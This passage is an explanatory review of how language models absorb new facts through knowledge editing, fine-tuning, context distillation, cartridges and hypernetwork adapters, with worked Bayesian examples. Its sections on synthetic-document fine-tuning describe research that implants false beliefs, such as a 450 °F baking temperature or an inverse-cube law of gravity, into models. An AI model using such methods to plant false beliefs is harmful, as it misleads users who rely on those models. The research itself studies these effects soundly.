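The Bayesian model calculates an answer's probability by counting the sentences that name it, after adding one imaginary sentence for every possible answer, as the uniform prior did for the coin. Suppose there are four possible institutions, and six of the eight sentences about Coates's education name Scions (these counts are invented). Scions then has a probability of (6 + 1) / (8 + 4), or 0.58. San Salvador University, which no sentence names, has a probability of 1/12, or 0.08. The model treats a request to change the answer to San Salvador as a large number of new sentences naming it, either 1,000 or the fewest that make it at least 95% probable. Here the fewest is 208, because (208 + 1) / (208 + 12) is 0.95.

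The Bayesian model predicts her occupation by averaging over the places where she might have studied. If 60% of San Salvador's former students are politicians, compared with 10% elsewhere, the edit raises the probability that she is a politician from 0.14 to 0.575 (0.95 × 0.6 + 0.05 × 0.1).

The transformer memorised more than 90% of the 100,000 facts in the corpus. Hase and colleagues then edited it with a rank-one LoRA adapter and tested 5,000 edit requests. The table covers the requests that should also have changed the answer about a dependent fact, such as occupation. Agreement is the share of cases in which the transformer gave the Bayesian model's most probable answer, and error is the average difference between the two models' probabilities.

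| Question | Agreement before | Agreement after | Error before | Error after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Edited fact | 0.90 | 1.00 | 0.20 | 0.04 |
| Dependent fact, same subject | 0.97 | 0.01 | 0.34 | 0.59 |
| Same relation, other subject | 0.91 | 0.90 | 0.21 | 0.20 |
| Other relation, other subject | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.34 | 0.34 |

The edit changed the requested answer and left other people's facts almost untouched, but it did not update the dependent facts to match. Coates's most probable occupation should have changed from Hollywood producer to politician, but the transformer's answer did not change. Across all requests, including those that should not have changed the dependent answer, agreement on dependent facts fell from 0.93 to 0.76.

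Whether this contradicts Bayes' rule depends on the prior. In the artificial corpus, a person's place of education alone determines their occupation, so the transformer's answer violates the rule. In real life, a reader who had seen ten articles calling Coates a producer would still think she was one after learning she had studied somewhere else. A commercial model's prior might likewise justify keeping its old answer in such a case.

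No prior can justify giving the same proposition two different probabilities, but the edited transformer did so. It completed the sentence about Coates with "San Salvador University", yet did not rate the statement that she had studied there as true. Its average error on such true-or-false questions rose from 0.40 before the edit to 0.52 after it. But the transformer was already badly inconsistent before the edit, and Hase and colleagues think it never learned what words like "not" and "or" mean. A larger model might do better.

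### Facts that work in one direction

Berglund and colleagues (2023) found a similar inconsistency in much larger models and named it the reversal curse. They fine-tuned GPT-3 on sentences about invented people, such as "Uriah Hawthorne is the composer of Abyssal Melodies". When a question followed the order of the training sentence, the model was right about 50% of the time for sentences that began with the name and 97% for sentences that began with the description. When a question reversed the order, accuracy was close to zero, and the model gave the correct name no higher probability than a random one. Showing the model other facts in both orders during training did not help.

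GPT-4 had a similar problem with facts from its original training. It could name a celebrity's parent 79% of the time, but when given the parent, it could name the celebrity only 33% of the time. For example, it could name Tom Cruise's mother, Mary Lee Pfeiffer, but not Mary Lee Pfeiffer's son.

"Joan Pryce is the director of Harwick" and "The director of Harwick is Joan Pryce" make the same claim, so a model that accepts only one of them can't have a coherent belief about Harwick. It could still have a posterior over weights, because the sentences are different strings. The weights that link Pryce's name to Harwick may overlap little with those that make the link in the other direction. If so, the dot product of the two sentences' gradients would be close to zero, and training on one sentence would barely change the probability of the other.

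The reversal curse depends on the training data and method. Golovneva and colleagues (2024) trained models on both the original text and reversed copies, which greatly improved their answers to reversed questions. Berglund and colleagues found that a model could answer in both directions if the sentence was in its context. Lampinen and colleagues later examined this difference between learning from training and from context in a controlled study. A company that trains a model on news about Pryce should therefore include sentences that start with Harwick as well as sentences that start with her name.

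### New facts in the wrong places

The opposite failure is that training on one fact changes what a model says about unrelated things. In *How new data permeates LLM knowledge and how to dilute it*, Sun, Aksitov and colleagues (2025) describe a model trained on a text claiming that people associate joy with the colour vermilion. After training, the model also called human skin, sand and polluted water vermilion. In one completion, it wrote that polluted water is often a muddy brown "but it can also be vermilion".

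They wrote 1,320 such texts with the help of a language model. Each contained one of twelve keywords, which were colours, places, jobs or foods, and the texts ranged from plain true statements to randomly shuffled words. The researchers trained PaLM 2, Gemma and Llama models on one text at a time, putting it in place of one of the eight examples in each batch for 20 to 40 batches. They then measured leakage, which they call priming, with the score

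average of p(keyword after training) / p(keyword before training)

over unrelated sentences on the same theme. If the probability of "vermilion" after "The color of sand is" rises from 0.0001 to 0.01, for instance, that sentence contributes a ratio of 100, though the model would still say it only once in a hundred times.

The best predictor of leakage was how surprising the keyword was in its text before training. Keywords with a probability below about one in a thousand leaked, while more predictable ones hardly did. This pattern appeared after only three presentations of a text, spaced twenty batches apart. When Sun and colleagues put the texts in the prompt instead, the link between surprise and leakage was much weaker, though still visible for some words, such as "electrician".

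One possible explanation is that a surprising keyword needs a larger change in the weights before the model can reproduce the text containing it. In PaLM 2, leakage did grow as the model memorised the text, but in Llama and Gemma the two were not linked. Sun and colleagues say they do not yet understand the mechanism.

They found two ways to reduce this leakage. The first rewrites the text so that other words lead up to the keyword and make it less surprising. This reduced leakage by a median of 75% in PaLM 2 and 50% in the other two models. The second discards the largest 8% of the weight changes. In PaLM 2, this reduced leakage by a median of 96%, and the model still remembered the text and predicted Wikipedia articles as well as before.

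If we treat the model's answers as beliefs about the world, leakage is a serious error, because a Bayesian would learn nothing about the colour of sand from a claim about joy. It is less clearly an error if we treat the answers as predictions about text. One example in eight in the main experiments mentioned the keyword, so a Bayesian tracking word frequencies would expect to see it more often. Ordinary training has no way to record that the word has become common without also changing what the model says about sand.

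### Forgetting

Catastrophic forgetting occurs because a network uses the same weights for many things. Near the end of pretraining, the slopes for all the old text roughly cancel out, so a tiny step in any direction hardly changes the total loss on that text. But moving one weight by Δ raises the old loss by about ½HΔ², where H is the curvature, so larger moves raise it much more. For the coin after forty tosses, H was 10.5, so moving θ by 0.1 adds about 0.05 to the old loss, while moving it by 1 adds about 5. When a developer takes several hundred steps on a few similar articles, the steps tend to point the same way, so the distances add up.

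The total can also hide declines on particular subjects. A step on the Harwick articles might improve the model's predictions of other business news and worsen its grasp of French grammar by the same amount. If the new batches contain no French, later gradients won't correct the damage.

Forgetting is harder to reconcile with Bayes' rule than leakage is. Learning to sort news by topic is no evidence against what one knows about sorting film reviews, yet the T5 model in the earlier comparison lost nearly all such skills after plain fine-tuning on fifteen tasks in turn. A Bayesian may give old observations less weight if the world is changing, but film reviews had not changed. The model forgot because the fine-tuning objective had no term for the old data. Replay, which mixes old examples into training, partly restores that term.

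### Small edits and their side effects

Knowledge editing is meant to avoid this damage by changing as little as possible. ROME treats a table of weights as a memory and rewrites it so that, for example, the input for "Space Needle" retrieves "London" instead of "Seattle". AlphaEdit also requires that the change not affect what the table retrieves for the inputs of a sample of other facts. If the second number in each of those inputs were zero, for example, AlphaEdit could change the second column of the table, because that column would be multiplied by zero for all of them.

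Ren, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Parameter-Based Knowledge Editing in Large Language Models*, explain why even small edits can cause wide damage. They look at the output of one layer, which is a long list of numbers, and find the directions in which it varies. For direction k they compare the change from an edit with the normal variation:

Rₖ = √n |cₖ| / σₖ

Here cₖ is the shift that the edit causes in that direction, and σₖ/√n is how much the output usually varies there, measured over n inputs. If the output usually varies by 10 in one direction and by 0.01 in another, a shift of 0.1 is 1% of the usual variation in the first but ten times the usual variation in the second. In one layer of Llama 3.1 8B, the largest σ was about 40 million times the smallest. If successive edits shift the output in the same way, the distortion grows in proportion to the number of edits.

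Later layers might ignore a direction that hardly varies, in which case distorting it would do no harm. Ren and colleagues acknowledge that their theorem concerns relative size, not meaning, and they call their theory a falsifiable hypothesis. For ROME, larger distortions correlated with lower scores on all four of their tests, with coefficients between −0.86 and −0.91, but for AlphaEdit they found no significant correlation.

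The experiments, presented at the machine learning conference ICML, are stronger evidence. Ren and colleagues compared editing methods with SCR, a simple retrieval method that leaves the weights unchanged. Earlier evaluations often tested a single edit, but a company's facts keep changing, so they also made long series of edits to the same model. The table shows scores in per cent for a version of Llama 8B that had learned to reason from DeepSeek-R1. Only the first column of scores comes from single edits.

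| Method | Direct question, one edit | Direct question, series | Reworded question | Unrelated question | Related question |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 3 | 3 | 3 | 15.5 | 4.4 |
| ROME | 36 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| MEND | 36 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| AdaLoRA | 18 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| AlphaEdit | 43 | 46 | 35 | 8 | 7.6 |
| SCR | 85 | 90 | 90 | 15.5 | 45.3 |

MEND uses a second network to calculate the edit, and AdaLoRA puts the edit in an adapter. Related questions test whether the model can use a new fact, such as by answering a reversed question or recognising another name for the same person. A score of 15.5 on unrelated questions means no damage, since the unedited model scored the same. After a series of edits, most of the methods left the model unable to answer anything. With AlphaEdit, the model kept nearly half of the edits but lost half of what it had known about unrelated subjects,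 and it could rarely apply a new fact. Retrieval did better on every question type and caused no damage.

The edits also affected general ability. Ten ROME edits lowered scores on mathematics tests by an average of 2.7 points, and a hundred brought accuracy close to zero. AlphaEdit was again the exception, with little loss after a hundred edits and slight gains on some tests. This result is hard to reconcile with the paper's general claim that editing weights consistently damages a model's core abilities.

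In some cases an edited model first gave the new answer, then returned to the old one while reasoning or made up an explanation to reconcile the two. Edits about events, which involve several people and details, worked even less well than edits about single facts. Ren and colleagues think editing may still work under carefully controlled conditions or with better safeguards. Their comparison does not include training the model on thousands of varied documents about each fact.

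### Training on many documents

Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, tested that approach and got much better results. One false fact was that bakers normally bake cakes at 450 °F instead of 350 °F. They had a language model write 40,000 documents that took this for granted, including news articles, textbooks and academic papers. They mixed these with 40,000 ordinary web pages and trained a LoRA adapter for Llama 3.3 70B on the mixture. They did this for 24 false facts, from plausible news to a claim that gravity follows an inverse cube law.

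The trained models usually applied these false facts, except the least plausible ones, without being asked about them directly. The tests included writing software for a smart oven and estimating what bakeries spend on maintaining their equipment. Models edited with AlphaEdit mostly failed the same tests, even though the researchers had broken each story into single facts to suit that method.

When Slocum and colleagues replaced the varied documents with 40,000 paraphrases of one description, the model answered direct questions about as well but made fewer of the indirect inferences. This suggests that the failure Hase and colleagues found was probably due to their training text, a single sentence with nothing to connect a university with an occupation. Their rank-one adapter may not have been too small, since Slocum and colleagues got strong results from an adapter of the same rank by training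 it for ten passes through the documents.

Part of the success may come from training documents that spell out the consequences. The language model that wrote them worked from a description that included background, supporting arguments and possible implications, so some of the trained model's apparent inferences might be close to things it had read. This can't explain all of them, because a model that had learned the false law of gravity also changed its estimate of how likely astronomers are to find planets around other stars.

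The results resemble Bayesian updating in one respect. Training implanted a false fact more fully when the original model had considered it more probable, and this prior probability explained nearly 60% of the variation on most measures. Plausible facts also needed fewer documents. The models usually began to accept a false fact after 2,000 to 10,000 documents (one to five million tokens), and training on more documents helped implant the least plausible facts.

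In other respects the beliefs were incoherent. The model with the false law of gravity used it to solve physics problems, but marked it as false when asked to find mistakes in a text that stated it. Slocum and colleagues also told the models that they had just been fine-tuned on something false and should answer from common sense and first principles. Neither this warning nor longer reasoning reduced belief in most of the false facts by much. A Bayesian who trusted the warning would have become much less confident, because it would explain why so many of the documents she had read agreed. The models had no record that the documents all came from one program.

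Here too, the false facts leaked into answers to unrelated questions when the models were trained without the ordinary web pages and a special tag at the start of each invented document.

A model's answers to questions may also be a poor guide to what it will do. *Misinformation Without Triggers* (2026) trained two copies of a model on the same texts, except that some statements named a country's true capital in one version and a false one in the other. The models then played a game that had not appeared in training, in which they chose among cards with city names. A model could favour the false capital on every direct question and still choose it in only a minority of games. It could also answer correctly and then choose wrongly. A third copy, which repeated the truthful training with a different random seed, showed how much two correctly trained models disagree by chance. So a company that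 asks its fine-tuned model who runs Harwick, and gets the answer "Pryce", should also check whose name the model uses when it writes a letter to the director.

### What the weights retain about a source

A reader can discount a claim if she remembers where it came from and when she read it. Some evidence suggests that a model's weights hold information about when it was trained on a claim. Krasheninnikov, Turner and Krueger (2025) fine-tuned a small Llama model on six similar sets of facts about named people, one set after another. They recorded the numbers inside the model, called activations, as it processed each name. The average activations for the six sets lay along a straight line in the order of training. A simple classifier could tell early names from late ones with about 90% accuracy, including names the classifier had not been trained on. After further training, the model's answers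 about when it had been trained on a name were correct about 80% of the time.

This is consistent with Bayes' rule, since a Bayesian can remember the order of two coin tosses and still give them equal weight. The trace would be a problem only if it changed the model's answers where order should not matter. It might help with Harwick, where later news is usually more accurate. The trace also complicates the experiments with false facts, because a model could in principle detect that it had learned a claim unusually late and treat it as less reliable.

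Labelling a claim as false may not fully stop a model from learning it. A gradient step on "It is false that Harwick will close a factory" still makes "close" more probable after "Harwick will", just as a step on the rumour alone would. The model has to learn separately that the opening words reverse the meaning, and it may repeat the rumour when a later question doesn't contain them. A Bayesian might also become slightly more suspicious after a company's denial if companies rarely deny baseless rumours, but not after a correction from someone she trusted.

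*Just as Humans Need Vaccines, So Do Models* (2025) nevertheless proposes training models on false claims that are each explicitly labelled as false and paired with a correction, so that they learn to recognise the typical patterns of misinformation, as a content filter learns from examples of abusive language. Whether this works probably depends on the correction, because training on a true statement makes that statement more probable, while a false claim with only a label mostly repeats the claim.

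*Implicit Meta-Learning May Lead Language Models to Trust More Reliable Sources* (Krasheninnikov et al., 2024) provides the best evidence that gradient training can take account of reliability. The researchers gave famous people meaningless aliases and trained a model on statements about which alias belonged to whom. Each statement began with one of two random tags. In the first stage, the training data also included questions and answers about the people, which agreed with the statements under one tag and contradicted those under the other. In the second stage, the model saw new aliases under both tags, without questions to show which statements were right. It then answered questions about the new aliases better if their statements had carried the tag that had marked correct statements in the first stage.

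The gradient formula was the same for both tags, but the first stage had changed the weights it applied to. The model may have learned to store statements with the reliable tag in a more usable form, or to draw on them more readily when it answers. Either way, its answers shifted in the direction Bayes' rule requires, though the experiment doesn't show that they shifted by the right amount.

Slocum and colleagues looked for a similar effect by rewriting their more realistic documents so that the claims came from well-known people and institutions, from believable invented ones, or from nobody in particular. The source made no difference to how strongly the model believed the false fact. Replacing technical language with everyday language did weaken the belief on some tests, but it also made the documents vaguer.

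The two results are compatible. In the tag experiment, the first stage gave the model many examples in which one tag predicted correct answers. The documents about cakes, by contrast, all agreed with each other, and nothing in the training contradicted them. A famous name did not help predict the next word of these documents, so training did not teach the model to rely on it. Real training text is somewhere in between. A reliable newspaper agrees with later reports more often than a forum does, but its name may be missing from the text, or too weak a clue for the model to learn much from it.

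*Programming by Backprop* (Cook, Sapora et al., 2025) used a similar two-stage design to teach skills. A model first trained on the source code of some small programs along with examples of what they did, then on only the code of other programs. Afterwards, it could run many of those other programs without the code in its context. One program's code could teach the model as much as a hundred worked examples. Training on code without the examples put little pressure on the model to learn what the programs did, because it only had to predict the text.

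This answers part of Hase and colleagues' objection that a few gradient steps are unlikely to trigger any process of belief revision a model has learned. Earlier training can make later gradient steps on a bare statement have wider effects. But Cook and colleagues' models still ran programs less reliably when they had learned the code through training than when it was in the prompt. To get a similar effect for news, a developer would first have to train the model on many statements from identified sources, along with questions showing which sources had been right and what followed from their claims.

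## Training the weights to reproduce what the prompt taught

Context distillation combines learning through the prompt with learning through the weights. A developer puts a new text in the prompt of one copy of a model, then trains another copy to give the same answers without the text. The change lasts, as after any fine-tuning, but the training target is the first copy's response to the text. *Learning from Interaction Experience via Localized Context Distillation* (2026) credits the method to Askell and colleagues (2021) and Snell and colleagues (2022).

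### How context distillation works

In the example of the forum post claiming that Harwick will close a factory, the teacher is the copy of the model with the post in its prompt, and the student is the copy without it. Both start with the same weights.

1. A language model writes many questions about the post, such as "Will Harwick close a factory?"
2. The teacher receives the post and a question, and writes an answer. The software saves the probabilities that the teacher gave to the possible next tokens at each point.
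3. The student receives only the question, and the software calculates its probabilities at each point in the same answer.
4. A gradient step changes the student's weights to bring its probabilities closer to the teacher's.

Charakorn, Cetin and colleagues (2026), in *Doc-to-LoRA*, write the loss as a KL divergence:

loss = average over questions x of KL(p(y | x, c) ‖ pₛ(y | x))

Here c is the text, y is an answer, p is the teacher's probability and pₛ the student's. The loss is zero when the student gives the same probabilities without the text as the teacher gives with it. The method needs many questions because a student trained on only one might learn only the part of the text that question covers.

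Ordinary fine-tuning on the post uses the loss −log pₛ(c), which is lowest when the model reproduces the post with probability 1. Suppose the teacher, like the careful reader, raises the probability of a closure from 0.1 to 0.143 in response to the post. If a single score determines the student's answer, each distillation step changes that score by the learning rate times 0.143 − p, where p is the student's current probability of a closure. Ten steps at a learning rate of 1 bring p to 0.128, and further steps bring it to 0.143, where it stays. If the developer trains the student on the answer "yes", the factor is 1 − p instead of 0.143 − p. Ten steps then bring p to 0.87, and it keeps rising towards 1.

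In distillation, the teacher's answer, rather than the learning rate or the number of passes, determines how far the student's belief should move. The teacher reaches that answer by conditioning on the text, and gradient descent only trains the student to copy it. If the teacher discounts claims from an unreliable forum, the student learns the discounted belief. The student also learns the teacher's mistakes, such as treating a satirical article as news, and nothing in the loss would correct them.

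### What the student doesn't learn

If a teacher model's prompt records equal numbers of heads and tails and the model predicts heads with probability 0.5, a student trained only to match that prediction learns the same thing whether the record covers two tosses or forty. It doesn't learn how much evidence supports the prediction. A developer could also train the student on the teacher's answers to questions such as "If the next toss is heads, what will you predict after it?", which a Bayesian teacher would answer differently after two tosses than after forty. This might teach the student something about the strength of the evidence, but many models misjudge that strength even with the record in the prompt, and the student would copy their errors.

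Order matters here too, because the student still learns by gradient steps. Suppose the developer distils last year's annual report and the press release about Pryce separately. When asked who runs Harwick, the teacher gives Pryce a probability of 0.02 after reading the report and 0.97 after reading the press release. *Overcoming Scaling Limits in On-Policy Self-Distillation for LLM Reasoning* (2026) proves that a student minimises this loss by matching the average of the teacher's answers over all contexts compatible with what the student sees. If the developer mixes the two sets of examples equally, the student therefore ends at about 0.50. If the developer trains on one set after the other, the student's answer leans towards the later set. A teacher with both documents in its prompt could compare their dates and answer "Pryce", so it is better to distil related documents together.

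The student also can't go back to the text to check a date or count the failed pump tests. Putting the text back in the prompt may not help. *When Context Returns* (2026) tested 14 combinations of models and tasks, using system prompts, hints for mathematics problems and descriptions of text games as contexts. In eight combinations, accuracy fell when the distilled student received the context again, often because the student abandoned answers it had got right without the context. In some others the context still helped, which suggests that the student had not fully absorbed it. A Bayesian would not change her answer after rereading something she remembered. However, these contexts were mostly instructions and hints, so the drop in accuracy is only indirect evidence that a student would count the same news report as evidence twice.

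### Self-distillation fine-tuning

In the procedure above, the student trains on answers that the teacher wrote. Once in use, it has to continue its own answers, including any mistakes. On-policy distillation therefore lets the student write the answer, and the teacher gives its probabilities for each next token along the way. *Online Experiential Learning for Language Models* (2026) gives the loss for an answer of T tokens as

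loss = (1/T) Σₜ KL(pₛ(· | x, y₁…yₜ₋₁) ‖ p(· | c, x, y₁…yₜ₋₁))

The student's distribution now comes first, so the loss mainly penalises tokens that the student considers likely and the teacher does not.

Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning*, used this approach to teach a model with 7 billion parameters about natural disasters that happened in 2025, after its training data ended. They used about 200,000 tokens of Wikipedia articles, along with questions and answers that GPT-5 had written about them. The student was given only a question, while the teacher was also given the article and the worked answer. They trained all the student's weights, and found that the KL divergence with the teacher's distribution as the first argument worked better than the version in the formula.

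The trained model got every detail right on 89% of direct questions, close to the score of a model with the correct article in its prompt. It also correctly answered 98% of indirect questions, such as which countries had needed humanitarian aid that year. When the teacher saw only the article, without GPT-5's worked answer, the score on direct questions fell to 75%, so the result depends partly on GPT-5's answers and partly on the model's own reading of the articles.

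Shenfeld and colleagues show that this training is equivalent to reinforcement learning, in which a model learns to produce answers that earn a high reward. The reward for an answer is

r = log p(y | x, c) − log p(y | x)

For the forum post, the reward is log(0.143/0.1), or 0.36, for "yes" and log(0.857/0.9), or −0.05, for "no". These ratios equal 0.3/0.21 and 0.2/0.21, the probability of the post under each hypothesis divided by its overall probability. So if the teacher is Bayesian, the reward for each answer is the logarithm of the factor by which Bayes' rule multiplies that answer's prior.

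The way they update the teacher may weaken this connection. Its weights are a running average of the student's, so the teacher gradually learns the same text that is in its prompt. Once its weights alone give the closure a probability of 0.143, adding the forum post to the prompt might raise that to 0.20, and the student would then train towards 0.20. A teacher with fixed weights avoids this double counting, but it produced worse students in their experiments. Those experiments used correct facts and demonstrations, for which extra confidence does little harm.

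The method also reduces forgetting. When Shenfeld and colleagues taught a model three skills in turn, the model kept each skill while learning the next. One likely reason is that reading an example changes a model's answers less than training on it does. On a task of choosing software tools, the KL divergence from the original model was 0.68 for the teacher and 1.26 for a model fine-tuned on the examples. Copying the teacher therefore keeps the student near its old predictions, which partly replaces the term for earlier data that plain fine-tuning omits.

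Because the student has to write an answer for every training example, the method takes about 2.5 times the computation and four times the wall-clock time of ordinary fine-tuning. It also needs a model that is good at learning from its prompt. On science questions, a model with 3 billion parameters did worse than after ordinary fine-tuning, while one with 7 billion did four points better and one with 14 billion did seven points better. Students sometimes began answers with "Based on the text..." although they had no text. Ignoring the first few tokens of each answer during training mostly stopped this. It was also difficult to use the method to train a model that normally answers directly to write out its reasoning first.

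### Cartridges

A developer can also distil a text into a short key-value cache instead of the weights, as Eyuboglu, Ehrlich and colleagues (2025) do in *Cartridges*. A model normally computes its key-value cache as it reads the prompt, so a document of 100,000 tokens produces 100,000 keys and values in each attention layer. A cartridge replaces them with perhaps 2,000, which the developer trains by gradient descent while keeping the model's weights fixed. The server then loads the cartridge in place of the document, and the model uses it as context.

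A procedure called self-study generates the training data. Software cuts the corpus into chunks of 512 to 4,096 tokens, and the model asks and answers its own questions about each chunk. The teacher has the chunk in its prompt and the student has the cartridge. On long medical records and scientific papers, cartridges matched the accuracy of a model with the full text in its prompt while using a tenth to a hundredth of the memory. They also worked for a 484,000-token textbook on Kalamang, a language with few written sources, although the model could read only 128,000 tokens at once.

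Eyuboglu and colleagues also tested the choice of training target. A cartridge trained to predict the corpus itself reproduced the text almost perfectly but did badly on other kinds of question. They then trained cartridges on the same self-study conversations with two losses. On translation from Kalamang, next-token prediction scored 24.9 and distillation scored 33.5 on a measure of overlap with the correct translation. Because the data were identical, the improvement came from matching the teacher's probabilities instead of only the words it wrote.

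The cartridge had fewer side effects than a LoRA adapter trained for the same purpose. As the adapter grew from 0.15 to 1.06 gigabytes, the model's accuracy on an unrelated general knowledge exam fell from 54.7% to 45.3%. With a cartridge about the same size as the larger adapter, accuracy was 54.3%. Given two cartridges, each trained on a different company's annual report, the model could answer questions that required both reports, without further training.

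Training a cartridge for a model with 8 billion parameters took about 30 minutes on eight high-end processors, so the method suits a text that many users will ask about. Cutting the corpus into chunks is also risky. If last year's report and the press release about Pryce are in different chunks, each teacher is given only one, and the cartridge may learn a mixture of their answers.

### Doc-to-LoRA

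Charakorn and colleagues train a hypernetwork, a network that outputs weights for another network, to predict the adapter that context distillation would produce. This avoids a new round of training for each document. The hypernetwork has 309 million parameters and was trained on about 3.2 million texts, most of them with ten questions each. The unmodified language model reads a new document, and the hypernetwork converts the resulting activations into a LoRA adapter. This takes less than a second, whereas ordinary distillation took over 100 seconds on short passages. With the adapter, the model can answer questions about the document without having it in the prompt.

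On short passages, the adapted model achieved 82.5% of the score it had with the passage in its prompt. On long documents, results ranged from about 85% on one set of questions to about half on two others. The adapters also worsened answers to unrelated questions. An adapter made from the sentence "You are a useful assistant" lowered the model's score on general questions from 0.201 to 0.096, while ordinary distillation of the same sentence did no harm. Charakorn and colleagues suspect that the hypernetwork learned to treat every question as being about the document because it was trained only on such questions.

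An outside evaluation, *Doc-to-LoRA Analysis* (Derehag, 2026), found further problems with the method. It was done for MidBrain, a company whose memory system normally puts text in the prompt. With one document, the adapted model's answers scored 0.755 for overlap with the correct answers, compared with 0.882 when the same text was in the prompt. On questions the model could answer with the passage in the prompt, 46% of the adapted model's wrong answers were correct answers to other questions about that passage. An adapter made from the press release might similarly lead the model to name Pryce when someone asks who ran Harwick before her. Derehag also reports that another paper, *The Override Gap*, traces failures on facts that contradict the model's earlier knowledge to the size of the adapter's effect. According to that paper, the effect is about the same for every document, whereas a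 Bayesian would update more on a press release than on a rumour.

To use several documents, Doc-to-LoRA adds up their adapters. This resembles Bayesian updating on independent pieces of evidence, whose log likelihoods also add up in any order. But an irrelevant document's adapter still changes the model's answers, whereas the document itself would leave a Bayesian's belief unchanged. In Derehag's test with eight documents, only one of which contained the answer, the summed adapters scored 0.198. The relevant adapter alone scored 0.740, and a model with all eight documents in its prompt scored 0.870. Shrinking all the adapters raised the combined score only to 0.301.

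*Latent Merger* (Yang, Kang and colleagues, 2026) found that adapters from a hypernetwork resemble each other much more than separately fine-tuned ones do. Adding them together might therefore amplify what they share and obscure what is specific to each document. Yang and colleagues instead combine the hypernetwork's intermediate numbers before it converts them into an adapter, which consistently worked better than combining finished adapters. Derehag had more success by giving the hypernetwork all of a user's long-term notes as a single document. Accuracy on questions about users' preferences was then 39.1%, within a tenth of a point of the accuracy with the notes in the prompt. In both cases, though, the prompt still contained excerpts from past conversations. *Encode Once, Answer Many* (2026) describes a newer hypernetwork that generates the adapters for all layers together, whereas Doc-to-LoRA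 generates each layer's separately.

Adapters can hold less of a document than they appear to. *Mostly Reading* (2026) trained adapters in five ways and tested them with the document in the prompt. An adapter trained on questions about the document, but not on its text, came second. Without the document, the same adapter did worse than the unmodified model at filling in missing facts. It had learned to find answers in a text without learning the document's contents.

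### Weight-space programming

A stronger language model can also write the effect of a prompt into another model's weights without gradient descent. *Weight-Space Programming Writes In-Context Learning and Matches Fine-Tuning in Language Models* (Skianis and Likas, 2026) tested this with four models, including Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra. Each received the weights of a small, half-billion-parameter model, sixteen examples of a task and a programming environment. The tasks included giving a word's opposite, naming a country's capital and adding seven to a number. The stronger model could run the small one up to fifty times and change any of its weights, but could not calculate gradients.

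Most editors used the same strategy. They ran the small model with and without the examples and measured how its activations differed at the last token of the prompt. This difference, known as a task vector, is nearly the same for every question in a task. They then wrote it into a unit of the network that activates only when the prompt has the right format:

output added by the unit ≈ (k · x)² v

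Here v is the task vector, x is the unit's input and k is a pattern that detects the format. If the format matches, k · x is 1 and the unit adds all of v. If k · x is 0.1, the unit adds only 1% of v, so ordinary text is nearly unaffected. The smallest such edits changed a few thousand numbers.

In completed runs on the six tasks, the edited models were about as accurate as the original model with sixteen examples in its prompt, which scored 89.3%. The rank-one formula of Dherin and colleagues scored only 13% when used as a fixed edit, which is consistent with the formula's dependence on the question. A task vector avoids this problem because it hardly depends on the question, but a document about Harwick should affect the answers to different questions differently.

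The edits' accuracy depended heavily on how the tasks were worded. When Skianis and Likas reworded the same tasks as questions and answers, accuracy with Fable 5.1's edits fell to 13%, compared with 89% for examples in the prompt. Editors told to expect four wordings averaged 78% across them. Counting the runs that never finished lowers Claude Opus 5.5's average from 90.4% to 80.5%. The editors also wrote extra examples from their own knowledge, and three of them did worse when they had to rely on the sixteen they were given. A few large edits damaged the model. One run taught a small Llama model to add seven perfectly but made it about twenty times worse at predicting ordinary text, as measured by perplexity.

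The edited models usually did not repeat the prompted model's mistakes. Where the prompted model was wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 12 to 20% of the time, compared with 13 to 18% for models trained by gradient descent. All of these tasks have a general rule or draw on common knowledge, which helps an editor correct the examples' effect. The experiments did not test whether an editor could insert a new fact, such as Pryce's appointment, that the small model could not get from any other source.

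## Experiments that compare the two routes

To compare prompting with fine-tuning fairly, researchers have to use the same information for both, and it has to be new to the model. Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues (2025), in *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning*, did this with invented facts. They either fine-tuned Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash on a collection of statements or put the collection in its prompt. For the largest collections, they included only one document in eight in the prompt, because the documents repeated many of the facts and the model handled longer prompts less well.

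### Conclusions that follow from new facts

One dataset came from the reversal curse experiments of Berglund and colleagues. It included, for instance, the fact that Daphne Barrington directed "A Journey Through Time", and the model had to pick the director from four names. The model was almost always right with the dataset in its prompt but almost always wrong after fine-tuning on it, although guessing would have been right a quarter of the time. The fine-tuned model always preferred other names that had come after a description in the training sentences, regardless of the question.

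Another collection contained pairs of statements such as "All glon are yomp" and "All troff are glon", from which it follows that all troff are yomp. The words are meaningless, so the model could not rely on prior knowledge. Fine-tuning on the statements led to better answers than guessing, but the model did much better with the statements in its prompt. The fine-tuned model may have relied on simple association, since a model that has learned to follow "troff" with "glon" and "glon" with "yomp" may also learn to follow "troff" with "yomp". Association gives the wrong answer for many arguments. For example, if some troff are glon and some glon are yomp, it is still possible that no troff are yomp.

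The richest collection described 110 kinds of animals and objects in 2,200 short articles, again with made-up words. Prompting still did better overall, but the fine-tuned model now answered some reversed questions correctly. Lampinen and colleagues think related facts helped. For example, if the articles state that birds include eagles and that eagles have wings, the model can use the wings to infer that eagles are birds. Prompting and fine-tuning both did badly when the articles gave only something's group and the model had to work out its other properties.

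The researchers then used the prompt to improve the training data. In one version, a language model rewrote each sentence in several ways, including in reverse. In another, it read the whole collection and wrote out everything that followed from one document combined with the rest. Fine-tuning on the original text plus these additions worked far better than fine-tuning on the original alone, and on many tests better than prompting.

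The additions contained no new information, since they all followed from the original statements. A Bayesian who had read those statements would already believe the additions. They still help fine-tuning because gradient steps on the original statements alone may not teach the model conclusions that the statements only imply.

Another of their results fits the gradient formula closely. When the additions were in use, splitting each document into separate sentences made training work better. When a document states the same fact twice, the second statement is easy to predict from the first. If the first statement raises the probability of "Pryce" in the second to 0.95, the gradient step there raises the score of "Pryce" by only 0.05 times the learning rate, compared with 0.99 times when the probability is 0.01. The model therefore learns less from the second statement than it would if that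 statement appeared alone.

### Many examples of one pattern

Fine-tuning does better when the task is to continue a pattern and there are plenty of examples. Ghosh, Das and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-tuning vs. In-context Learning in Large Language Models*, taught an artificial language made of digits to 18 models with 0.5 to 13 billion parameters. The language's grammar builds each string in stages. For example, at the last stage one symbol turns into either "3 1" or "1 2 3" with equal probability. The models received between 1 and 1,024 strings, with no instructions, either as training data or in the prompt.

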